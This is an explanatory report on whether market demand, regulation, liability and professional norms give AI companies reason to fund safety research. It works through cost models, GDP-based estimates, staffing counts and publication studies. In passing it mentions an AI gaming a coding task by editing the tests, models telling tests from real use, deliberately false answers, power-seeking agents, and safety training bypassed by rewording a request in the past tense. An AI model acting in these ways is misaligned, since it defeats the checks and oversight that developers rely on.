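# Whether social and institutional incentives can sustain adequate investment in AI safety research

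## Why AI companies may spend too little on safety research

AI safety research tries to find, prevent or reduce unintended or dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Before a chatbot goes on sale, for example, a safety team might test whether it will explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Alignment, one aim of this research, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests should fix the program rather than change the tests. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. For example, engineers might find a training method that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems on the same computers.

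Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that researchers first developed this method for safety. The method also made chatbots much more helpful.

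Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do a good deal of safety research, which competes for money, staff and computing power with everything else they do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a lab as dividing its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Many economists and policy researchers expect the safety share to be too small unless somebody outside the lab rewards it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, gave an early and full version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

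### Four separate questions

People who complain that AI companies neglect safety may mean that the companies spend too little on safety research, that they fund the wrong research, that developers don't adopt the results, or that the resulting methods don't work. A company could double its safety budget and still have the other three problems.

Much of the evidence on whether companies spend enough is opinion. Trout (2025) cites a survey in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should have "more" or "much more" priority. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey suggests a shortfall but does not estimate its size in dollars.

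Published papers make it easier to study whether the money goes to the right research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which are done before release. They gave less attention over time to problems that appear once a system is in use, such as bias, and there were large gaps in research on healthcare, finance and misinformation.

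AI companies can fail to make full use of safety research that already exists. Trout cites press reports that leading labs had tests for dangerous capabilities but rushed them, or ran them only after releasing the model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers' safety methods do not yet let them give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Some models can also tell a test from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust. Better incentives might bring more funding for work on these problems, but they cannot guarantee solutions.

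### Published findings are a public good

A public good is something many can benefit from without paying, so private buyers tend to fund too little of it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, applies this idea to AI using the two standard tests. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it. An oil reserve is rivalrous and excludable. Ocean fish are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep anyone from catching them. Academic journals are non-rivalrous but excludable, since any number of people can read an article but the publisher can shut out non-subscribers. A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable, which makes it a public good.

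AI companies can use the safety research their rivals publish without helping to pay for it. Suppose a lab spends a year working out how to detect when a model is deliberately giving false answers, and then publishes the method. Every rival can use it immediately, and it works just as well for the lab that developed it. Each company therefore has some reason to wait for another to do the work, which economists call free-riding. If they all wait, their total spending on safety research falls below what they would have been willing to fund jointly.

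Trout expects the problem to be worst for exploratory research, where most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether the idea is good. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem in a model of an AI supply chain, where the company that provides the underlying AI system may underinvest because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

However, free-riding discourages research of every kind. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes how early inventors make later breakthroughs possible without collecting the profit from them, and bear a fixed cost that imitators avoid. The results of capability research also leak to competitors. Free-riding alone would therefore lead to too little research overall, but it does not explain why safety research would be more underfunded than other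 research.

### Much of the harm falls on outsiders

AI companies may spend too little on safety research partly because an accident can hurt people who have no dealings with the company. This harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians as well as the people in the car, but the company only has to keep the people in the car as customers. With AI, the people harmed can be further removed from the customer. If a court buys biased software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made of a person without consent, where the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts.

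Askell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a company cannot lose more than it can pay. If an accident would bankrupt it, making the same accident ten times worse costs its owners nothing extra, so they have little financial reason to guard against the worst outcomes in particular.

### Delay can cost a company its lead

Safety work also takes time. A company that delays a model for two more months of testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, whose haste then puts pressure on everyone else. Economists have built formal models of such races. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some industry insiders thought the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Trout observes that many of the start-ups were losing money fast in 2025 and had to keep growing to keep their investors. The people running them probably saw falling behind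 as a more immediate danger than a rare catastrophe.

The strength of this effect depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may be worth little, since a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Spending on safety research also doesn't always slow a lab down. Gan notes that a lab can take computing power for safety from its customers' share without delaying new capabilities. Customers then get worse service, which hurts the lab commercially.

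### What companies already have reason to fund

These points do not apply equally to all safety research. Computing power and skilled researchers are private goods, because a chip or a working day used on one project is unavailable to another. A lab can stop others from using a technique for as long as it keeps the technique secret. Much safety work also improves the product of the company that pays for it.

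False statements by chatbots are the clearest example of a safety problem that companies can win business by fixing. They annoy customers and keep AI out of jobs where mistakes are expensive. Trout concludes that competition should produce plenty of research on frequent, visible failures like these, but too little on rare catastrophes. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that companies competing to sell the best programming assistant may also make AI more controllable, even if none of them set out to make it safer.

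The publication record fits this fairly well. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked what each type of work did for a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Better use of human feedback, which improves the product directly, made up 39% of the papers. Three types of work were scarce and, in their judgement, likely to stay that way:

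| Type of research | Papers out of 80 | Why a company gains little from it |
|---|---|---|
| Building small models that misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | 1 | It may alarm the public, invite regulation and create evidence of negligence |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | When something goes wrong, it is unclear whose system is to blame |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | Any pay-off is distant, and current methods still sell |

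These counts are limited evidence because they leave out unpublished work, and labs have good reason to keep some of it private. Publishing research on resisting attacks, for instance, could help the attackers. The profit motive also does not fully explain which research companies publish. Interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, had the second-largest share of the papers, at 24%, although its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. Askell and colleagues likewise treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case and do not consider it a plausible description of real firms.

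AI companies are most likely to spend too little on safety research when its results are useful to everyone, guard against a rare disaster, and don't increase next year's sales.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far a company's interest can diverge from the public's. All the numbers in it are inventions.

Suppose one AI system could cause one catastrophic accident, and that safety research lowers the chance. With s standing for safety spending in billions of dollars, let the probability of the accident be

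0.1 × exp(−0.5s).

With no spending, the risk is 10%. Each additional $1.4 billion or so halves the remaining risk, so most of the reduction comes from the early spending.

Whoever decides on the budget faces two costs, the spending itself and the expected loss, which is the probability of the accident times the damage it would do. If the loss is L billion dollars, the total is

s + L × 0.1 × exp(−0.5s).

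It pays to keep spending as long as another dollar of research prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. The best stopping point comes where the two are equal, that is, where 0.5 × 0.1 × L × exp(−0.5s) = 1. Solving for s gives

s = ln(0.5 × 0.1 × L) / 0.5.

Suppose a firm is worth $400 billion, so it can lose at most that much in an accident. For the firm, L is 400, the best safety budget is 2 × ln(20), or about $6.0 billion, and the remaining risk is 0.5%. If the same accident would cost society as a whole $20 trillion, then L for society is 20,000, the best budget is 2 × ln(1,000), or about $13.8 billion, and the remaining risk is 0.01%.

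The firm would expect to lose money by raising its safety spending from $6.0 billion to $13.8 billion, because the extra $7.8 billion would reduce its own expected losses by only about $2 billion. The same increase would reduce society's expected losses by about $98 billion.

The same calculation can include free-riding. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the American public and regulators turned against the whole nuclear industry, and Trout thinks AI companies share a similar risk. Suppose an AI accident would cost five such firms $400 billion each, and all five can use the same research. Together they stand to lose $2 trillion and would do best to spend $9.2 billion on the research. But once their total spending reaches $6.0 billion, no single firm gains by adding to it, so spending stops there.

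| Whose losses count | Loss from the accident | Best total spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $400 billion | $6.0 billion | 0.5% | $100 billion |
| Five firms acting together | $2 trillion | $9.2 billion | 0.1% | $20 billion |
| Society | $20 trillion | $13.8 billion | 0.01% | $2 billion |

In this case, cooperation within the industry closes slightly less than half of the spending gap. The rest of the gap comes from harm to people outside the industry.

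The result depends heavily on the assumed rate at which money buys safety, 0.5, and nobody knows the true rate. At a rate of 0.1, the firm would spend $13.9 billion and society would want it to spend $53 billion. The example also leaves out competition between AI companies and assumes that executives think only about what their company can pay. Trout doubts that they do, and guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. On that view, competition distorts safety spending more than limited assets do.

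### Four channels that could close the gap

Drug companies also gain by being first to market, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Something similar might happen for AI safety research through four main channels. Public or philanthropic science funders can pay directly for findings that no company would buy. Through markets, customers can reward a company if they prefer safer products and can recognise them. Regulation can require the work or make a company answer for damage to outsiders, such as through liability law. Professional norms influence researchers through the rewards and penalties they face or through what they want to do.

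The nine cases below are attempts to fund safety research through one or more of these channels. Each is detailed enough to examine how the incentive works, how much research it funded and what kind, and whether anyone used the results. The cases include formal models and proposals as well as actual spending and laws, because some of the incentives have little track record so far.

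## How much safety research would be enough

Economists have tried to use the value of the lives at risk to calculate how much spending on AI safety research would be enough, while a group of well-known AI researchers has asked for a fixed share of research budgets. Their answers are far apart. Companies publish so little about their safety spending that it is hard to tell how far they fall short of either one.

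### Putting a price on the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asked what share of its income a population that cared only about itself would give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people can spread the payment out at 5–10% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Jones accepts there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

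A large willingness to pay does not justify spending the money if it would achieve little. Jones therefore adds assumptions about what spending can do. The main case assumes that:

- With no spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. A second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on.
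- A life is worth $10 million today. In ten years a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so the value falls to $7.5 million. After a small discount for the delay, that is about 122 times what an average person consumes in a year.

Removing all of the removable risk would then be worth 0.5% × 122, or 0.61 of a year's GDP.

Let s be the share of GDP that society spends each year. Ten years of spending adds up to 10s years' worth of GDP, which divides the removable risk by 2^(10s). It pays to raise s until the next dollar is worth as much to people as consumption as it is as protection. With Jones's numbers, that happens when

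2^(10s) = 4.2 × (1 − s)².

The 4.2 is the 0.61 from above times 6.9, the rate at which the first spending reduces the removable risk. The left side rises with s because each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because people value their remaining income more as they give up more of it. The two sides are equal at s = 0.158, so the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

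Jones then changed the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Main case | Lower value: best share of GDP | Higher value: best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
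| Years until the danger | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

The best share changes most when people are no longer assumed to be selfish. If they also care about one future generation the size of the present one, it rises to 29.5%. Among the assumptions in the table, the size of the risk and the part of it that spending can remove matter most, each changing the best share by about 15 percentage points. Only their product enters the equation, so a large risk that nobody can reduce justifies no more spending than a small one. The best share is below 15.8% if spending is much less effective than in the main case, because the money would be poorly used, and also if it is much more effective, because less money would be needed.

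If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero. To see how often this happens, Jones solved the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, 65% gave at least 1%, and fewer than 2% fell in between. In this model, society should spend either a great deal or nothing, depending largely on how effective the spending is. Jones had to assume that effectiveness because nobody has measured it.

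Jones's percentages cover the cost of anything that lowers the risk, not just research. In the Covid comparison, that cost was mostly lost output. For the United States, 15.8% of GDP would be roughly $4.6 trillion a year, far more than safety researchers could use.

Other economists reach similarly large numbers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks. However, this figure assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no research programme can do. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without giving special weight to people in the distant future.

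### One third of research budgets

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The fraction is a judgement about priorities. The paper does not estimate how much risk a third would remove or explain why a quarter would be too little.

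This target is a share of what companies already spend, whereas Jones's estimate is based on what the public could lose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cites press reports suggesting that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training its models. A third of that training cost would be about $1.4 billion. One per cent of American GDP, a level of spending justified in most runs of Jones's model, is about $290 billion.

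No frontier lab has shown that it meets the target. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety work (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). OpenAI promised in 2023 to give alignment research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, which would still have been less than a third.

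Gan offers a way to calculate what share of a single lab's computing power should go to safety research. The example is an imaginary lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months. A regulator lets safety research take computing power from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of their service over that period. If the safety share has to stay constant, the best choice is about 15%, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Giving safety research about 26% early on and then going back to 5% cuts the chance further, to 52%, because early findings protect against more of the later danger.

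These figures depend on a guess about how productive safety research is. Gan took the guess from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and interpreted the group's judgement to mean that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan presents the results as consequences of that scenario, not as forecasts.

### How many people do the work

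The number of people working on AI safety is easier to estimate than the amount of money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, estimated that there were about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in its author's 2022 count. About 600 did technical research, up from 300. The other 500, up from 100, worked on policy, governance and advocacy, and many of them did no research.

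The author listed every relevant organisation they knew of, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn entries and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time workers. Four large AI companies accounted for only 90 of the 600 technical workers: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50.

Readers challenged several of these numbers. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised at how low the company figures were. The author agreed that they might be too low, since they leave out staff who spend only part of their time on safety. A third reader noticed that the new count had raised the estimates for earlier years by including organisations missing from the old one. If a later count also finds missing organisations, this reader suggested,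 the true number for 2025 could be 50–100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 technical workers.

Part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 since 2022 comes from hiring and part from more thorough counting, and the post does not separate them. In its model, the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year. One commenter thought that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of the field.

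The author argued that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, citing the roughly 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project. But the author's other examples ranged from one person, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme, so past projects are a poor guide to how many people AI safety needs. One reader replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

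Even a large error in the count would not close the gap with Jones's figures. If each of the 1,100 workers cost $10 million a year, including computing power, the total would be $11 billion, or about 0.04% of American GDP.

### What companies disclose

Frontier labs do not regularly publish what they spend on safety research, and outside estimates do not provide the figure. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. It could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

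Anthropic released its 6% figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure covers 13 to 20 July and depends on what the company counts as safety work. Research led by AI systems took about 12% of the same computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic warned that the share does not directly measure its effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model.

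Anthropic disclosed much more about its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. The prospectus describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty does not set a minimum for safety research. Gan used the prospectus to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's spending on computing power, but took the safety share from the one-week snapshot. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

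Without regular figures on safety spending, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab's safety work is keeping up with its growth or whether it has kept a promise to spend more. They also cannot measure additionality, which is how much research a payment or rule causes beyond what would have happened anyway. Suppose a new law requires more testing, and a lab announces a testing team of 50 people. Outsiders would need to see the lab's safety budget from before and after the law to know whether it hired all 50 or moved them from other safety projects.

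*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to produce such figures for computing power. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips and sort the jobs into capability work and other work. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category. An outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties, such as their financial statements.

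The public might still have to trust much of what the auditor says without seeing the evidence. The testing organisation METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors, and a detailed breakdown of research spending might raise the same concern.

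### Why the safety share is a weak measure

Even an accurate safety share would depend on what the company counted as safety. Much research improves both safety and capability, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Dean and Larsen would count all mixed work as capability research, though they admit they cannot draw a sharp line. Suppose a hypothetical lab spends 4% of its research budget on pure safety work, 30% on mixed work and 66% on pure capability work. Its safety share is 4% under Dean and Larsen's rule, but counting the mixed work as safety raises the share to 34%, which meets the one-third target with no change in the lab's research.

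The result also depends on whether the share is of money, staff, computing power or publications. Researchers who study small models or theory use few chips, so a lab could have many safety researchers and still devote a small share of its computing power to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares companies' publications but warns that Google DeepMind's list of papers is not equivalent to the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic choose for their websites.

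The share of a lab's resources that goes to safety does not show how much safety research the lab is doing. A lab can raise that share by cutting capability research, without adding any safety projects. That might reduce the danger by slowing the lab down, but it would not produce any new safety findings. In a fast-growing lab, safety research can grow a lot while its share stays constant. Gan's imaginary lab doubles its computing power every six months and gives 5% of it to safety, so the amount for safety doubles too.

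Giving safety research more computing power may also speed up learning only modestly. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from watching a lab's models in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. On those assumptions, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Some labs may have plenty of money but too few researchers or chips. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in the autumn of 2026, and the company says that demand for its computing power has usually exceeded supply. A lab in that position could double its safety budget and get little extra research. If few experienced safety researchers are available, much of the new money will go to higher salaries, and new hires will still have to compete with product teams for chips.

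## What customers' demand for safe products pays for

AI companies can earn money from safety research if customers will pay more for a safer product. Tsoy modelled how this could work when one company provides an AI model and several competing businesses build it into their services. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with travellers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or have to pay a penalty. The AI company suffers no direct harm, but the agencies will pay it more for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes.

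### From safety training to fees

The model has four stages:

1. The AI company decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the AI company over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers by deciding how many bookings to offer, and prices adjust.

At each stage, every company tries to make as much profit as it can and takes the later stages into account. Safety training lowers an agency's costs according to the formula

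c = a + b / n^β.

In this formula, c is the cost of handling one booking, including the average cost of the chatbot's mistakes, and n is the amount of safety training data, set to 1 for a model with no extra training. The constant a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b is the added cost of mistakes with no extra training. The exponent β determines how quickly more data reduces those mistakes. Tsoy took the formula's shape from research on how AI systems' errors fall as their training data grows.

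Suppose that a is $10, b is $2 and β is 0.5 (these numbers, like the others in this example, are inventions):

| Safety training examples | Cost of avoidable mistakes per booking | Total cost per booking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| 100 | $0.20 | $10.20 |
| 10,000 | $0.02 | $10.02 |

The first 99 extra examples save $1.80 per booking, and the next 9,900 save only 18 cents.

How much data an agency uses depends on what the savings are worth to it. If each example costs $1, and cutting the cost of a booking by $1 would raise the agency's profit by $1 million, the most profitable number of examples is (0.5 × 2 × 1,000,000)^(2/3), or 10,000. At that point, another example would cost as much as it brought in.

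### Competing customers spend more, the provider too little

Tsoy found that competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. For example, a travel agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take travellers from its rivals. The agency gains from attracting them, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because they were already customers of another agency.

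Suppose five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 would mean identical). One agency gains $1 million if it alone cuts its cost per booking by $1. If all five make the same cut, competition forces prices down and each gains only about $273,000. Agencies that could agree on their safety spending would therefore stop at about 4,200 examples each instead of 10,000. The best amount is about 8,900 when travellers' savings from the lower prices are also counted. If the services were less alike, the competing agencies would spend too little by this standard.

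More competition does not always make products safer. As agencies enter the market, each sells fewer bookings and has less to gain from lowering its costs.

The AI company's safety training helps every agency at once, so the company has more reason to invest as it gains customers. But the agencies negotiate only after the company has spent the money, and it collects only part of what they gain. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety training, but they don't because each negotiates alone.

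The shortfall can be large. Suppose 10,000 of the provider's examples are only as useful to an agency as 100 of its own, because they are less relevant to travel. Suppose also that the provider and the agency split the gains equally through a fixed subscription. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider then collects only a quarter as many examples as would maximise total profit. If it charges for each use instead, it collects about an eighth as many. Fees for each use raise the cost of a booking and lose the agency some travellers, so every dollar the provider receives costs the agency about $1.41.

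Travellers may not notice this shortfall. In the model, agencies make up for whatever the provider leaves out, up to their preferred level, which is 10,000 examples here. The finished chatbot is just as safe, but five agencies pay separately for work that one company could have done for all of them. The provider's choice affects the final level of safety only if the provider does so much training that the agencies do none of their own.

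### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy compares four ways for a government to increase safety spending:

| Measure | Effect on safety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the finished product | Rises if the standard is above what businesses would do anyway | Businesses may stop using AI |
| Audit that sets a minimum for the provider's model | Rises only if the provider's training alone exceeds the level businesses would choose | The provider may leave the market |
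| Fines for accidents | Rises, because mistakes cost more | Lower profits may slow the adoption of AI |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to the right company | The government needs to find the money |

Fines and subsidies can have the same effect on safety. In the example, an agency would increase its training data from 10,000 examples to about 15,900 if fines doubled the cost of mistakes or a subsidy halved the price of data. Either would cut avoidable mistakes per booking by about a fifth. A subsidy should go to the agencies if they do some of the training, and otherwise to the provider. Subsidising the provider can also make up for what the agencies fail to pay it, and the government could recover some of the cost by taxing the industry.

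A law that makes the provider responsible for accidents may only move existing liability from the agencies to the provider, in which case the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody's safety spending changes.

None of these measures reduces total safety spending in Tsoy's model. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler assumptions about costs and its lack of bargaining and competing businesses. But Tsoy assumes that the government enforces its rules perfectly, which requires an audit that can measure safety accurately.

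### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It fits mistakes that are frequent enough for a business to see their cost and for more data to reduce them predictably. A travel agency can count complaints about bad advice, but it cannot use them to estimate the chance that the same AI will help someone make a biological weapon. Frontier labs do tell investors about such dangers. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, *Fortune*). But a travel agency would not pay a higher fee to reduce these risks, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

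The model also has little to do with research in the usual sense. Its companies pay for more data and training using existing methods. A discovery that made every training example more effective would be like an increase in β, but no company in the model can pay for such a discovery.

Tsoy's main measure of the public interest counts even everyday harm only in part. It includes travellers' savings but not their losses when the chatbot misleads them. Adding those losses can justify more safety training, but not always, because training also makes bookings cheaper. People then book more and suffer more of the mistakes that no amount of training can prevent.

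Tsoy assumes a single provider and so leaves out rivalry between frontier labs. Tsoy suggests in an appendix that having several providers would lower fees without changing safety spending, as long as switching between them is costly for businesses. If switching were free, price competition would leave the providers with no profit. Businesses can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In that case nobody collects fees for the shared safety training, and total safety spending is generally lower.

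The model is theoretical and does not estimate how much real customers spend on safety. There is some evidence that customers hold back when they do not trust a product. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on surveys of organisations that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, 75% of respondents let agents make some changes to live software after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. The share fell to 56% in August, although so large a fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered. Such caution gives AI companies a reason to make agents more reliable.

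### Which research companies have reason to do

Delaney and colleagues looked beyond everyday errors and asked which kinds of safety research benefit the company that does them. They drew up 11 categories from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. To find papers, they went through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched an online archive for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three. They read the titles and abstracts of the 80 papers and put each paper in the category that fit it best.

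An error in the review's code left relevant papers out of the first version, which was corrected in September 2024. The keyword search also missed Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The review's count of zero papers on risks from interactions between AI systems therefore does not mean that the companies did no such work.

Of the 30 papers that were not about human feedback or interpretability, 19 fell into two categories with fairly clear commercial uses, robustness and testing for dangerous abilities. The table gives the main incentives for six categories:

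| Type of research | Papers out of 80 | Why a company might fund it | What might put it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | It opens markets such as surgical robots and driverless cars | A more cautious system may perform less well at its best |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for it | A failed test may harm the company's reputation |
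| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers make AI usable for more important work | Some of the methods are still very theoretical |
| Stopping AI from seeking power or resources | 3 | The company may be liable for serious accidents | It could make agents less useful |
| Making a model forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | Similar methods help with privacy law | It does not make the model more useful |
| Containing a model that may act against its developer's wishes | 0 | The company could use models it does not fully trust | Customers may not like the idea that it has such models |

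Safety and commercial value can conflict in the case of power-seeking. A business that uses an agent to manage its supply chain wants the agent to make complex plans and pursue its goals persistently. The same traits make safety researchers worry about an agent gaining too much control. Reducing everyday mistakes, by contrast, often benefits both the customer and the public.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on honesty, and on containment if outside researchers showed that it was promising.

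### What companies have published since

Later studies give some support to the idea that companies study the failures their customers can see. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI. They divided each paper among institutions according to its authors, and their sample had about 2.3 university papers for every company paper. The ratio varied widely by subject:

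| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 |

Companies published almost as much as universities on accuracy, which matters to anyone who pays for a chatbot or coding assistant. They published far less on misinformation, which often hurts people who are not customers. The medical figures are harder to interpret, because universities often have hospitals and medical researchers nearby. All these counts miss papers that use different words for the same problems.

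Strauss and colleagues say commercial pressure is only part of the explanation. They also blame a concern with existential risk, which they think led companies to treat the model itself as the main danger and pay less attention to how people use it. If they are right, lab leaders' beliefs motivate some of the research that helps customers least.

Safety research outside companies has changed too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked the subjects of safety papers across the field. Between 2020 and 2025, the share on robustness, defences, limiting AI abilities and analysing threats rose from 18% to 60%. The share on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%. The share on agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas like agency and intelligence mathematically, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The paper links these changes to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers a product to attack and protect.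 The percentages are unreliable for years with fewer than 50 papers.

AI companies differ in whether safety work is a growing share of their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Its author suggests that Anthropic may just have started publishing more about its products. If so, commercial success can lower the safety share of a company's publications even when the company hasn't cut safety research.

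### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of alignment research that spread because it made products better. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. If a user asks it how to cancel a booking, it might respond with a list of other questions that travellers ask, because such lists are common on the internet. After further training on people's ratings of its responses, it is much more likely to answer the question.

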